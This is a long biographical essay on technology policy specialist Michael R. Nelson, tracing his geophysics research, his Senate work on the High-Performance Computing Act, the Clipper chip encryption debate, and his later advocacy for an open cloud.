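# Michael R. Nelson: a career in US internet and technology policy, from Al Gore's Senate staff to the Carnegie Endowment

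## From geophysics to the Senate: training and the High-Performance Computing Act, to 1993

Michael R. Nelson, usually called Mike, is an American specialist in technology policy who trained as a geophysicist. He started in Washington on the staff of a Senate subcommittee that Al Gore chaired. He then followed Gore to the White House, where he worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, and later moved to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. After leaving government, he worked at IBM, Georgetown University, Bloomberg Government, Microsoft and the web security company Cloudflare, listed here in the order that the Internet Governance Forum's *Nelson, Michael* gives. He is now a nonresident scholar in the Asia program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank.

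### Rocks, earthquakes and a Senate job

Nelson earned a bachelor's degree in geology at the California Institute of Technology and a doctorate in geophysics at MIT, according to *Michael Nelson*, an online biography from his IBM years published by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. His doctoral thesis, *I. Paleomagnetism and crustal rotations along a shear zone, Las Vegas range* (Nelson, 1988), combines a study of southern Nevada with one of earthquakes in the Tien Shan in central Asia. Both studies deal with how the interior of a continent deforms. Peter Molnar was his adviser.

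In Nevada he worked on a shear zone, a belt where two stretches of crust have slid past each other. Some rocks keep a faint magnetic record of which way north lay when they formed. If the block that holds them has since turned, the record points away from north by the angle of the rotation. Nelson and Jones published an article on this, *Paleomagnetism and Crustal Rotations Along a Shear Zone, Las-Vegas Range, Southern Nevada*, in 1987, the year before the thesis. Geologists who later worked in the nearby Gale Hills found clockwise rotations of 20 to 90 degrees and explained them by rotating blocks much like those Nelson and Jones had proposed.

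The Tien Shan is a mountain belt more than 2,000 kilometers long, running through western China and what was then Soviet central Asia. Its earthquakes are unusual because the nearest recent plate boundary, where India collided with Asia, is more than 1,500 kilometers to the south. *Source Parameters for 11 Earthquakes in the Tien Shan, Central Asia* (Nelson, McCaffrey and Molnar, 1987) analyzed earthquakes from 1965 to 1982 that a worldwide network of seismographs had recorded well. The team digitized the traces and used a computer program to generate artificial ones for a trial fault, adjusting its angle, direction of slip and depth until the artificial traces fitted the real ones. Earlier estimates of the fault directions had differed by as much as 45 degrees for the same earthquake, and the depths in the standard international catalog were often off by more than 30 kilometers. The new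 depths were accurate to within 3 to 7 kilometers. The earthquakes came from thrust faults, on which one slab of rock rides up over another, so the range is shortening from north to south, much as the Rocky Mountains of Colorado, Wyoming and Utah did when they formed. The study did not cover the region's largest earthquakes, which had struck earlier in the century, and the team could not get most of the data from about 20 Soviet stations in the area.

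It is unclear how Nelson, a seismologist, got onto a Senate staff in the year of his thesis. His biographies list him only as professional staff from 1988. The obvious route was a congressional science fellowship, under which a scientific society sponsors a researcher to work for a year in a member's office or on a committee. Vicki Zwart's history of the American Geophysical Union's program describes fellows writing memos and speeches, meeting lobbyists and helping to draft bills, but does not mention Nelson. One of the union's earlier fellows, Dana Isherwood, handled energy for Gore, so the program had already placed someone with him. The Geological Society of America's *Congressional Science Fellowship* lists James Evans and Elizabeth Robinson for 1987 to 1989, and the American Institute of Physics' *AIP Congressional Science Fellows, 1988-2010* (2010) lists only Arthur Charo for 1988–89.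 If Nelson came in as a fellow, the geophysical union probably sent him.

The job was with the Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space, a panel of the Senate Commerce Committee. Unlike a senator's personal staff, who handle the senator's votes, mail and home state, a committee's professional staff specialize in a subject. They line up witnesses and prepare questions for hearings, draft bills, negotiate wording with the House, the agencies and other senators' aides, and write the report that goes with a bill to the floor. Gore chaired the subcommittee and directed its work, but another Democrat, Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, chaired the full committee, and a bill had to satisfy more people than Gore. The podcast summary Plutopia's *Mike Nelson* calls him Gore's science advisor, which may fairly describe what he did for Gore but was not his Senate title.

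### The High-Performance Computing Act

Gore had been interested in computer networks for about a decade when Nelson arrived. He entered the House in 1977 and the Senate in 1985, and in the early 1980s he was calling for a national network of "information superhighways." At the time, 56,000 bits per second counted as high speed, and by Gore's account only the makers of optical fiber were interested in the idea. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, who designed the internet's basic protocols, later called Gore the first elected official to see that computer communications could matter beyond science and scholarship.

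The first of Gore's bills that led toward the Act only required OSTP to study networks for research computers, including the supercomputers at universities and federal laboratories, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Supercomputer Network Study Act of 1986*. OSTP, an executive branch office, gave the work to a group from several agencies and then proposed a national research network, before there was a bill to build one. In 1988 a committee under Leonard Kleinrock, a computer scientist at UCLA, strongly backed the proposal in a report, expecting gains in scientific productivity and commercial spinoffs, as the IT Law Wiki records. After this report, Gore began to draft what became the Act.

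Gore linked two problems, scientists' limited access to supercomputers and foreign competition. Supercomputers could simulate experiments that were too expensive or impossible to run. Engineers at Ford, for example, could crash a simulated car for a fraction of the cost of a real one and observe many more variables. But scientists needed a fast connection to such a machine to do this kind of work. In *National High-Performance Computer Technology Act*, Gore (1989) presented his new bill, S. 1067, as part of a battle to keep the United States ahead in advanced computing and networking. He had two Republican cosponsors, James Jeffords and David Durenberger. The Senate passed a version of the bill unanimously in October 1990, but the House adjourned without acting on it.

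Gore tried again on January 24, 1991, with S. 272, the High-Performance Computing Act. It had 18 cosponsors, five of them Republicans. George Brown introduced the House companion, H.R. 656, four days later. Both bills were almost identical to the one the Senate had passed the previous fall, which had not much pleased librarians and educators, according to College & Research Libraries News. Gore had spoken to the librarians about the network at their Chicago meeting eleven days before he introduced the bill. The witnesses at the subcommittee's March 5 hearing included a university chancellor, a vice president of Apple and a research director from the drug company Eli Lilly. The American Library Association (1991) submitted a statement arguing that the network could revolutionize research and education. The bill had a revised text nine days after the hearing.

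The House Science Committee approved its own version on May 7, and the Senate passed S. 272 on September 11. The House passed it with an amendment on November 20, and the Senate accepted the amendment two days later. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill into law on December 9, 1991.

The law set up a federal program in supercomputing and networks, with OSTP to coordinate the agencies. Its centerpiece was the National Research and Education Network (NREN), for which the National Science Foundation (NSF) was a lead agency. Government, universities and industry were to develop links that could carry a gigabit (a billion bits) per second, nearly 18,000 times the speed considered high when Gore took up the subject. The House added provisions for computing work at the Department of Education, the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. Kleinrock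 put the funding at $600 million, a figure most later accounts repeat. It is a rough guide at best, because the law only authorized spending over several years, and each agency still had to obtain the money in its annual budget.

The law offered less to the general public. Its text referred to access for researchers, educators and students "as appropriate," and when the final version came before the Senate, Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, said for the record that even this was a goal, not a requirement. According to the Plutopia summary, Nelson contributed to legislation that "allowed public internet access," but that description fits what Gore hoped the network would lead to better than it fits the Act's wording.

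### Mosaic, and what would have happened anyway

Funds under the Act went to the University of Illinois and its National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where Marc Andreessen, later a founder of Netscape, and other programmers released the Mosaic web browser in 1993. Mosaic, the best-known product of this funding, made the web easy for non-specialists to use, and many historians date the internet boom from it. Andreessen later said of the work, "If it had been left to private industry, it wouldn't have happened," or at least not until years later.

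Andreessen was comparing public money with private money, so his remark doesn't show what the Act did, though people often quote it as proof. Without the Act there would still have been public money. The NSF was already paying for a national research network in the 1980s and had supported the Illinois center since the middle of that decade. The internet had some 313,000 computers on it in the fall of 1990, a year before the law. The Bush administration also had its own plans. According to the transcript in the George Bush Presidential Library's *Remarks Signing High Performance Computing Act 1991* (1991), the president said at the signing that the Act would carry out initiatives from his 1992 budget. Presidents often claim credit at signings, but OSTP had been working on the network since before Gore's first full bill.

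Most of the spending would therefore probably have gone ahead, but with less coordination between agencies and less protection when budgets were tight. The web came from CERN, the European physics laboratory, independently of the Act. Somebody would have written an easy graphical browser for it, probably within a few years. It is harder to guess whether that browser would have come from a university and spread as freely as Mosaic did.

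Nelson himself has placed the decisive moment before the law he worked on. At a Brookings Institution panel, *Cloud Computing for Business and Society* (2010), where he was arguing for open standards in cloud computing, he said the internet exists because the Defense Department chose TCP/IP, an open set of rules for moving data between networks, over the proprietary systems that companies were selling. He dated the choice to the late 1980s, though the military's research network had switched in 1983.

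### Nelson's part in the law

Nelson's current Carnegie Endowment profile, *Michael R. Nelson*, calls him "the lead Senate staffer" for the Act. His ITU biography, from more than twenty years earlier, uses the same phrase. The two sources therefore repeat a single claim, of the kind people supply about themselves, and no independent confirmation of it has turned up.

Documents from the time wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, since congressional aides rarely sign their work. Martin Schoffstall, of the network company PSI, posted the bill to a mailing list on internet privatization with the names of Gore and 17 other senators at the top (Schoffstall (1991), in *the NREN bill itself*). The Clinton White House's page on the vice president, *Al Gore*, credits him with introducing the law and steering it to passage. Bush thanked his budget director, his science adviser and the heads of the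 agencies.

The closest source to a staff account is *Latest news from Congress on High-Performance Computing* (1991), a Senate Commerce Committee bulletin sent out online on May 10, 1991. It reports that the House committee had cut some verbiage after the administration complained, but that "the meat is still there," meaning the five years of funding, the network and the coordinating role for OSTP. The writer seems to have known the bill in detail. The bulletin is signed "Senate Commerce Committee Staff," and Nelson could well have written it, but so could a colleague. *New Gore bill and testimony* (Calcari, 1991), a notice from April of that year, tells a few people where to download the revised bill and the hearing transcript. One addressee is an "mnelson" at the NSF, who may or may not be the same man. Even if he is, the notice would show only that he was on the list.

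The evidence for the claim is mostly Nelson's timing and position. He joined the subcommittee in 1988, the year of the Kleinrock report, and stayed until 1993, so he was there for S. 1067, its failure in the House, and the whole course of S. 272. His subcommittee held the hearing, and a technical bill of this size needed an aide to run it from day to day. Nelson had recently earned a doctorate at MIT and had spent years fitting computer models to data, which made him a natural choice. The claim is probably true in the sense a Senate aide would mean it, that he managed the bill for the senators responsible for it.

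Nelson's role as lead staffer was smaller than authorship. The agencies and OSTP had worked out the plan for a network, and Gore had pressed the subject since before Nelson finished his degree. Brown and the House Science Committee reworked the text, and the administration got some of its objections met. A lead staffer's contribution is getting all of these people to agree on one text, and such work is rarely credited to anyone by name. Gore seems to have been satisfied with it. When he became vice president in 1993, Nelson went with him to the White House to work on the National Information Infrastructure, the new administration's name for the wider successor to the research network.

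## The Clinton White House and the FCC: the information infrastructure and the Clipper chip, 1993 to the late 1990s

Nelson was special assistant for information technology at OSTP from 1993 until January 1997. He worked for Gore and for John Gibbons, the president's science adviser and head of OSTP. Nelson's biography at Michigan State University's Quello Center lists telecommunications, encryption, electronic commerce and information policy among his subjects. Gibbons had directed Congress's Office of Technology Assessment for nearly 14 years and owed his new job mainly to Gore and a few influential members of Congress, according to Physics Today's *Conversation with Jack Gibbons on Coordinating Science Policy*. In its February 1993 plan, *Technology for America's Economic Growth*, the administration promised that OSTP would lead on science and technology policy, working with Gore. As a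 special assistant, Nelson ran no agency, so his job was mostly to get the departments to agree, much as he had done with Senate committees.

### The information infrastructure at home and abroad

Under the administration's plan for the NII, companies would lay the lines, make the equipment and run the services, while the government would pay for research, put its own information online and change the rules of the communications market. Gibbons (1993), in *Information Infrastructure and HR1757*, put the proposed federal spending at more than $5 billion over four years. In 1993 the Technology Reinvestment Project, which the Pentagon's research agency led, had $472 million to give out. By the White House's count, it received almost 3,000 proposals asking for $8.5 billion, many of them for work on the NII. According to the White House, Gore also challenged an industry audience at the Academy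 of Television Arts and Sciences to connect every classroom, library, hospital and clinic by 2000.

The Information Infrastructure Task Force coordinated the federal agencies and took advice from a council of 25 people from industry, labor, academia, public interest groups and local government. Gore first presented the worldwide version, the Global Information Infrastructure (GII), in Buenos Aires in March 1994. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration issued a formal policy statement, *The Global Information Infrastructure*, in February 1995. A key aim abroad was to persuade governments to open their telephone monopolies to competition so that prices would fall.

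The fullest record of Nelson's part comes from a White House forum on science and national security on March 29 and 30, 1995. The White House's white paper for the forum, *The Global Information Infrastructure* (1995), ranked both infrastructures among the administration's top priorities. Nelson chaired the panel on the GII with John Gage of Sun Microsystems and wrote up the discussion in *Global Information Infrastructure* (Nelson, 1995). He opened the discussion by defining the GII as "a system to enable anyone to get and distribute the information they need," at a price they could afford. The information might be a bank balance or reruns of *I Love Lucy*. Thousands of companies would build and run the system, for uses nobody could yet imagine.

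Some of the panel's recommendations were very basic, such as giving every cabinet secretary a hands-on demonstration of the World Wide Web, broadcasting data to computers over Voice of America frequencies, and helping poorer countries computerize customs and land records. The investor Esther Dyson warned against American aid for new networks where local firms already sold the service. She said that such firms in Russia regarded US-funded networks as unfair competition, and that grants of $10,000 to $20,000 to small businesses and other groups that wanted to connect did more good there. The panel also listed dangers, including propaganda, sabotage of computer systems and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. Nelson was summarizing a group that included officials, executives and academics, so it is hard to say which of these ideas were his.

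The sharpest argument was over encryption. Most industry participants wanted the government to lift its export controls, and officials answered that this would deprive the president of intelligence about weapons, drug cartels and terrorists. The panel agreed only that the world urgently needed a cheap, standard solution. By then Nelson had been working on the problem for two years.

### How the Clipper chip worked

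The idea for the Clipper chip came from the previous administration, according to *Clinton, clipper and crypto*, an opinion essay Nelson wrote for The Hill around 2015, when he worked at Cloudflare. AT&T wanted to sell businesses a telephone with military-grade encryption, but US law limited exports of such equipment. In the last months of George H. W. Bush's presidency, the National Security Council worked out a way to let AT&T export the phone while still allowing wiretaps on criminals who used it. Gore then set up an interagency group to assess the plan.

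The White House announced the Clipper chip program on April 16, 1993, and described it as voluntary (White House, 1993). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had designed the system and its encryption method, Skipjack (ACM, 1994).

Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key. The government split a copy of the key between two databases so that neither keeper could use it alone. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. Along with the encrypted speech, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, encrypted with the permanent one. Investigators with legal authorization would record the call, read the serial number from the block and take it to the two keepers. With both parts they could rebuild the permanent key, decrypt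 the temporary key and listen to the call.

Investigators' access therefore depended on the block of data. A receiving chip would not work without a valid block, but it checked validity with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Labs showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed. The two phones would then encrypt the call normally, but investigators would find a meaningless serial number. The NSA replied that it had known this all along, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005).

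### What the agencies, companies and critics wanted

The FBI wanted to remain able to understand the communications it wiretapped. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that called for police to be able to decrypt communications in real time and for a ban on encryption that did not allow it. In public, the administration said Clipper was voluntary. But according to MIT OpenCourseWare, documents that became public in August 1995 showed that the FBI had concluded in 1993 that the scheme could succeed only if the law banned the alternatives. People who had already suspected this were reluctant to trust further assurances.

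The NSA was more concerned with intelligence from abroad. Stewart Baker, its general counsel at the time, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency feared encryption products from large companies. It did not much fear programs by hobbyists or small firms, because they would contain mistakes it could exploit. An AT&T phone was a large company's product, and key escrow would let it go on sale while the government could still decrypt its calls.

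One Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to hold half the keys, but the department also had to look after exporters. William Reinsch, who ran its export controls, told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, he preferred that they buy an American product rather than an Israeli, Russian or French one that the US government knew nothing about.

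Software companies wanted to export strong encryption without escrow. Many sold their weaker export version everywhere because making a separate, stronger one for Americans was a nuisance. In June 1993 their trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the world market and 133 American ones, and argued that the export controls were causing American companies to lose business to foreign competitors. Civil liberties groups objected to escrow in principle. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (1994) wanted public standards and looser export controls, and rejected the premise that government and industry should design escrow systems. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the FBI, thought it would be foolish to make every conversation on the network immune from lawful interception.

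Early in 1994 the administration set up an interagency group on encryption and wiretapping. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council chaired it, and its members included the FBI, the NSA, and the departments of Commerce, Justice, State and Treasury. The White House announcement, *Working Group on Data Security*, lists Nelson as the OSTP contact, one of three people to call for information. The group was to develop technologies like Clipper and evaluate alternatives to them, which left plenty of room for disagreement about what the policy was.

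### February 1994

The administration approved Clipper as a federal standard on February 4, 1994, and chose NIST and the Treasury Department to hold the keys. The advisory council on the NII held its first meeting on February 10, in the Old Executive Office Building. Mitchell Kapor, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), told Gore that more than half the council's members had serious reservations about Clipper.

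Gore's reply surprised the people who heard it. That evening McCandlish (1994), in *FLASH*, circulated a report by Daniel Weitzner, a lawyer at the EFF, on Gore's conversation with Kapor, Dyson and Nelson. According to Weitzner, Gore called the choices announced on Friday "low level decisions" that got out before proper analysis, and would have preferred the courts, or perhaps some trusted private firms, to hold the keys. Weitzner also reported that Nelson said there was real interest in doing escrow in software instead of on a chip.

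Jayne Levin, editor of *The Internet Letter*, published her own interview with Gore from the same occasion. Gore objected that both keepers belonged to the executive branch, so neither could act as a check on the other. "I raised hell about that," he told her. "That's going to be changed."

On February 11 Nelson sent a short "Correction" to Interesting People, a mailing list run by the computer scientist David Farber. Nelson wrote that Gore had said the proposal could be improved, adding in brackets, "We all know that!" But Gore, according to Nelson, had not indicated that he was abandoning the idea or reconsidering decisions that he and other top officials had made less than ten days earlier.

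The next day, in *Would Mike Nelson Please Explain His Mission?*, Gordon Cook (1994) criticized the message on the mailing list where Gore's network bill had circulated in 1991. Cook read the message as a hint that Weitzner, and therefore Levin too, had misquoted Gore, and called it disingenuous spin. Weitzner had never claimed that Clipper was dead and had said outright that it was not. When another subscriber, Marty Salo, guessed that Levin had simply reused Weitzner's report, Levin (1994) replied that she had been face to face with Gore, was the only reporter there, and had it on tape. Gore had also told her, when she asked directly, that the administration's position on Clipper was "not locked in stone."

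Nelson's message was a little more accurate than Cook allowed. Its first point, that Gore was not abandoning Clipper, agrees with every account. The second is true only on a narrow reading. Gore was plainly reconsidering who should hold the keys, but he had also said that low-level officials made that choice, so it was arguably not a decision by "top officials." Cook anticipated this defense and asked Nelson whether he meant to use it. No answer has turned up. Someone who read only the correction would have thought that nothing was going to change, although Nelson had heard Gore say otherwise.

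Salo suggested that Nelson had acted hastily to reassure the NSA that Gore was not backing down. That seems the most likely explanation, because Nelson's office was responsible for keeping the agencies in agreement. They had agreed on a policy after months of argument, and six days later Gore had disowned part of it in front of its best-known opponents.

### Gore's letter to Cantwell

Maria Cantwell, a Democrat whose congressional district included Microsoft, had introduced a bill to relax the export controls. On July 20, 1994, Gore (1994) wrote to her with a compromise. He explained that Clipper was a standard for telephones, not for computer or video networks. For those networks, the government would work with industry on a cheaper escrow system that could run in software, would not rely on a classified method, and would be voluntary and exportable. As one option, private companies could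 hold the keys. Anyone holding keys who released one without legal authority would be strictly liable. Export controls would stay in place while the administration studied them for five months.

The letter includes two ideas from the February conversation, private key holders and the software escrow that Nelson had mentioned. It does not mention Gore's preference for the courts or promise to replace NIST and Treasury as the keepers of Clipper's keys. There is no record of Nelson working on the letter, and the reference initials at the foot, "gcs," are not his.

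Administration officials told the reporter Brock Meeks that moderates had spent months pressing for a less intrusive scheme, and that the NSA had lost ground when news of Blaze's discovery got out. An unnamed official quoted in Meeks (1994), *Jacking in from the "Where's Middle Ground?" Port*, called Clipper "the Bosnia of telecommunications." Outsiders disagreed about how much Gore had conceded. Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, saw "no change in policy," while EFF (1994) declared Clipper "a dead end." The chip was a dead end, as the EFF said, but Senator Leahy was right that the administration had not given up key escrow, and it spent another three years trying to make it work.

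### Why it failed, and what Nelson made of it

The government had agreed to buy thousands of Clipper phones, and according to Nelson nobody else bought any. The chip was expensive, used a lot of power and came from a single small manufacturer. Clipper phones did not work securely with other makers' encrypted phones, as MIT OpenCourseWare points out, so the first customers would have had few people they could call securely. Because Skipjack was secret, outsiders suspected that it gave the intelligence agencies a second way in. Foreign buyers also worried that Washington would hold their keys and decide which governments could have them.

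The wider policy outlasted the Clipper chip. In July 1996 the administration announced "key recovery," under which private parties would hold the keys. That October Gore offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys, up from 40, if they promised to build products with key recovery. Eleven firms, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on it, though it is unclear how many of them meant to deliver. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to support key escrow, the European Commission rejected it, and by the end of the year the policy was finished.

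Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in 2021 to find out why the escrow policy had failed. Nelson was not one of them. Most pointed to the companies' argument that foreigners would refuse to buy American products with escrow. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the interagency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor." Richard George of the NSA disagreed and gave more weight to court rulings against the export controls and to public anger over privacy. Baker accepted that the companies had prevailed but said nobody had looked closely at whether their claim was true. Eleven people's memories after a quarter of a century are not conclusive, but McConnell was closely involved and had no obvious reason to overstate the software industry's influence. The chip itself had hardly any customers, so its failure needs less explanation.

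Nelson's essay is his most direct account of his White House years. He wrote that Clipper was "by far the most difficult and contentious" technology issue of the four because the FBI, the NSA and Commerce had such different priorities and so much of the information was highly classified. He concluded that "intentionally weakening encryption is a bad idea" and applied this to the FBI and British officials who were again asking for access to encrypted phones and messages. He argued that they had not explained how such access could work, why anyone should trust it or how to stop foreign governments from abusing it, and that criminals with any skill would install something else. He wanted the FBI to work with industry on other ways of investigating crime.

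Some of this applies better today than the rest. A costly chip from one supplier is a poor guide to a software change that a company could send to a billion phones. The problems of trust and of foreign governments are as hard as they were, and the point about criminals may be stronger, since good encryption is now free and easy to install. Baker drew the opposite lesson, telling Jarvis and Martin that the NSA had been right and that the harm from criminals and terrorists with unbreakable encryption was only beginning to show.

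Nelson was also writing for an audience that by then mostly agreed with him, and he worked for a company that sold web security. He used "we" both for the officials who decided to promote Clipper and for those who came to see that as a mistake, and he never said which side he took in the meetings. He defended the policy publicly in February 1994, but that was his job, so it isn't good evidence of what he thought.

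### The FCC, 1997 to 1998

Nelson left the White House before key escrow collapsed. He joined the FCC in January 1997 as director for technology policy and stayed until he went to IBM in July 1998, according to ICANNWiki, a reference site on internet governance. His own biography says that at the FCC he helped draft policies on electronic commerce, new technologies, the reliability and security of telephone networks, and the transfer of the internet's domain name system to private management. The record is otherwise thin, and no speech, paper or ruling with his name on it has turned up from those eighteen months. The Commerce Department, not the FCC, led the work on domain names, so his role in it was probably advisory.

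## IBM, Georgetown and the technology companies: the case for an open cloud, late 1990s to 2019

According to his eSpeakers profile, Nelson joined IBM in July 1998 as director of internet technology and strategy and stayed almost ten years. His team worked with university researchers on what IBM called the Next Generation Internet and helped shape its technical standards. It also explained the company's plans to customers, officials and the press. According to his ITU biography, he also organized IBM's role in the Global Internet Project, a coalition of 14 telecom and computer companies.

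Smith's *Next Generation Internet on the way* quotes an interview with The Dallas Morning News in which Nelson predicted that much more of the internet would run on Linux and other open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. He said this would make it easy "to put the pieces all together" and was a big reason for IBM's enthusiasm. He made much the same case for open technology after he left IBM.

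### The Internet Society

While at IBM, Nelson was also vice president for public policy at the Internet Society, a nonprofit that supports the bodies that write the internet's technical standards. He chaired its 2002 conference before taking the post, probably in 2003. *Minutes of Board Meeting No. 30* (Huitema, 2002) shows that David Maher still held the post in November 2002 and was about to resign, so the January 2001 start date in a copied profile at Icebreaker Labs can't be right. Nelson left in January 2007, according to ICANNWiki.

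The society chose an American who worked for IBM. At the November meeting, the trustee Brian Carpenter had asked for a successor who started from neutral positions, and had suggested someone of international stature to counter anti-American feeling.

Governments were then arguing over who should run the internet. At a United Nations summit in Geneva in December 2003, which Nelson attended, many speakers called for more government control. A few months later he led a session on the subject with James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology. According to the Coalition for Networked Information's summary of the session, some of this pressure came from internet telephone and video services, which threatened the profits of established phone companies and broadcasters. Nelson argued that the internet worked because it was decentralized. *Internet Standards, Internet Policy, and Internet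 Governance* (2005), the Oxford Internet Institute's abstract for a talk at Oxford, describes the internet as "designed to be almost unmanageable," with little need for management from the top.

The abstract ends by describing the next phase of the internet, in which software and databases in different companies and countries would work together. Nelson expected this to raise new government concerns about privacy, security, liability and intellectual property. Four years later he was writing about nearly the same concerns about cloud computing, the use of software, storage and processing power on remote computers over the internet.

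### Georgetown and the open cloud

After IBM, Nelson became a visiting professor in Georgetown University's Communication, Culture, and Technology program. His Internet Governance Forum biography gives January 2009 as his start date, but he was there by September 2008, when Technology Liberation Front's *Still Cloudy on Cloud Computing* (2008) reported on his remarks at a Google workshop. He told the workshop that a technology develops first in hardware, then in software, people, organizations and finally policy.

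Nelson published three pieces on the cloud in 2009. "Building an Open Cloud" appeared in the journal *Science*. The argument is easiest to follow in the other two, which share much of their text. "The Cloud, the Crowd, and Public Policy" appeared in *Issues in Science and Technology* that summer, and "Cloud Computing and Public Policy" (Nelson, 2009) was a September briefing for the OECD, which hired him as a consultant.

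Nelson divided personal computing into three phases. In the first, people kept programs and data on stand-alone machines. In the second, the web gave them access to data everywhere, though most programs still ran on their own computers. In the third, the programs would move to the internet too. A stolen laptop would no longer mean lost work, and a phone or a car could serve as the terminal because the heavy computing would happen elsewhere. Small firms could rent systems they could not afford to buy. Because developing countries were short of trained technicians, he expected them to gain the most, provided they had decent connections.

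Nelson believed the biggest gains depended on combining services from different companies. A user might take data from one provider, process it with another's software and store the result with a third. For this to work, the providers need common formats and "middleware" as well as an internet connection. Middleware is software that connects other programs and handles jobs such as letting a user sign on once for all of them. Nelson called the result a "Cloud of Clouds," after the description of the internet as a network of networks.

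In the OECD paper he sketched three ways the market could develop:

- **Clouds:** A handful of companies control the market through their size, proprietary technology and favorable government policies. Their systems do not connect.
- **Cloudy Skies:** Large companies with proprietary systems still dominate. Customers can move data between them but cannot easily combine their services.
- **Blue Skies:** Thousands of organizations use open standards and open-source software to link their systems into one global cloud.

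He doubted that companies would reach the third outcome unprompted. Network operators had connected to each other in the 1980s and 1990s because their customers wanted it and it was profitable, but a cloud company with a head start might earn more by locking its customers in.

Nelson proposed using government purchasing to solve the problem. He thought agencies should require that any cloud service they bought work with other systems, and that the supplier provide a plan for moving to a competitor later, but should not specify a particular standard or company's service. Because governments buy so much, he expected suppliers to agree on open standards to get the business, as he believed they had when federal agencies adopted the internet's protocols.

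In Issues in Science and Technology, he cited as a warning some governments' decision in the 1980s and 1990s to make Microsoft Word their standard word processor. He argued that they should have chosen an open standard, such as the Open Document Format, and made every vendor support it. Some of them later had to bring antitrust cases against a monopoly they had helped create.

The example is weak. The Open Document Format became a standard only in 2005, so no government could have chosen it in the 1990s. The main American and European cases against Microsoft concerned Windows, web browsers, media players and servers, not Word. Requiring every vendor to support one format also specifies a standard, which Nelson had just advised against. IBM was among the format's main backers while he worked there. He left the example out of the OECD paper.

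IBM also had an interest in the wider argument, because open standards suited companies that were trying to catch up with Amazon. The *open cloud manifesto* (2009), which asked providers to commit to open principles, is hosted on an IBM server, and Nelson cited its almost 200 endorsers as a hopeful sign. There is no indication that IBM paid for any of his 2009 work, but he was recommending as a professor what he had promoted as an IBM director.

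### When to regulate

In the summer essay, Nelson called premature regulation "the greatest concern." He wrote that the cloud would become basic infrastructure and governments would want to require high quality everywhere, but nobody yet knew which underlying services the cloud needed, how much price and quality should vary, or how best to make it reliable. Early rules could lock in the wrong technology. For outages and lost data, he thought industry best practices, insurance and contract law might work faster than an agreement between governments.

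He was milder when writing for the OECD, whose readers were mostly government officials. He now described premature regulation as "one concern." The forecast he attributed to "some leading technologists" had been that 80% or even 90% of the world's computing and storage would be in the cloud within five to ten years, and it fell to more than half. He may have changed his mind over the summer, or the OECD's staff may have wanted more cautious claims.

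Nelson used the 80% figure again on a Brookings Institution panel in January 2010, but only as something that could happen in ten years "if we get it right." Brad Smith, Microsoft's general counsel, gave the keynote and asked Congress for a new law on privacy, security and the conflicting demands of different countries. In a poll Microsoft had commissioned, more than 90% of the public and of senior business leaders worried about the security and privacy of their personal data in the cloud, and most respondents wanted the government to set rules.

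Nelson thought some of Smith's changes to old laws made sense, but he thought it more important that governments be careful buyers and say what they would not do. His model was the Clinton administration's report on electronic commerce, which he had worked on with the White House adviser Ira Magaziner. By his account, every page included something the government would leave alone. He did want clear rules on when police could read data in the cloud and whether they needed a warrant, a question close to the one he had dealt with over the Clipper chip. He also wanted companies to give each customer an audit trail showing who had looked at their data, when and why.

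Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objected to the idea of an open cloud. He saw the cloud as just remote data storage, all of which people could already reach through an open standard, the internet. Atkinson said that if Nelson wanted open software in the cloud, he should want it on every desktop too. Nelson replied that he expected proprietary and open-source programs to coexist, and only wanted open formats and interfaces so that users could move their data from one program to another. This answers the objection about software but doesn't explain why companies would open their interfaces if keeping them closed was more profitable.

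Jaeger and colleagues (2008) argued in *Cloud Computing and Information Policy* that existing laws did not seem to fit the cloud, and that companies and users were going ahead in the hope that the law would catch up. Customers who build their operations around one provider's services find it expensive to leave, so delaying the rules leaves more of this dependence to undo.

Nelson's case for waiting works well against detailed rules on reliability or quality, where legislators would have been guessing. It is much weaker against a simple duty for providers to let customers leave with their data, which requires little knowledge of engineering to write. He favored that duty but wanted to impose it through government contracts. He also warned the Brookings audience that two or three companies could end up controlling the cloud without the right steps in the next two or three years. That warning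 is hard to reconcile with his advice to wait for "a lot more experience," unless government purchasing alone could prevent that outcome in time.

### How the argument has aged

Nelson's larger forecast was too high. Companies moved a great deal of work to the cloud, but many still did much of their computing on their own premises when the ten-year period ended in 2019. Phones and laptops became far more powerful instead of turning into the simple terminals he expected. He was more accurate about how people would use computers, since most now keep much of their mail, photographs and documents online.

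He was right to worry about concentration. A few large companies, led by Amazon and Microsoft, came to dominate the market for rented computing power, and their customers seldom switched. The result looks most like the Cloudy Skies scenario. Customers can move their data for a fee, but combining services from rival providers still takes a lot of work.

Open-source software spread through the cloud, as Nelson had predicted at IBM, but it did not open up the market. Companies can fairly easily replace a plain rented machine running Linux, but they find it much harder to give up a provider's own databases, security tools and billing systems. By about 2014, *View from the Cloud*, an article by researchers who wanted an open marketplace, was arguing that providers' restrictions made it difficult or impossible for customers to use much of the new research on the subject.

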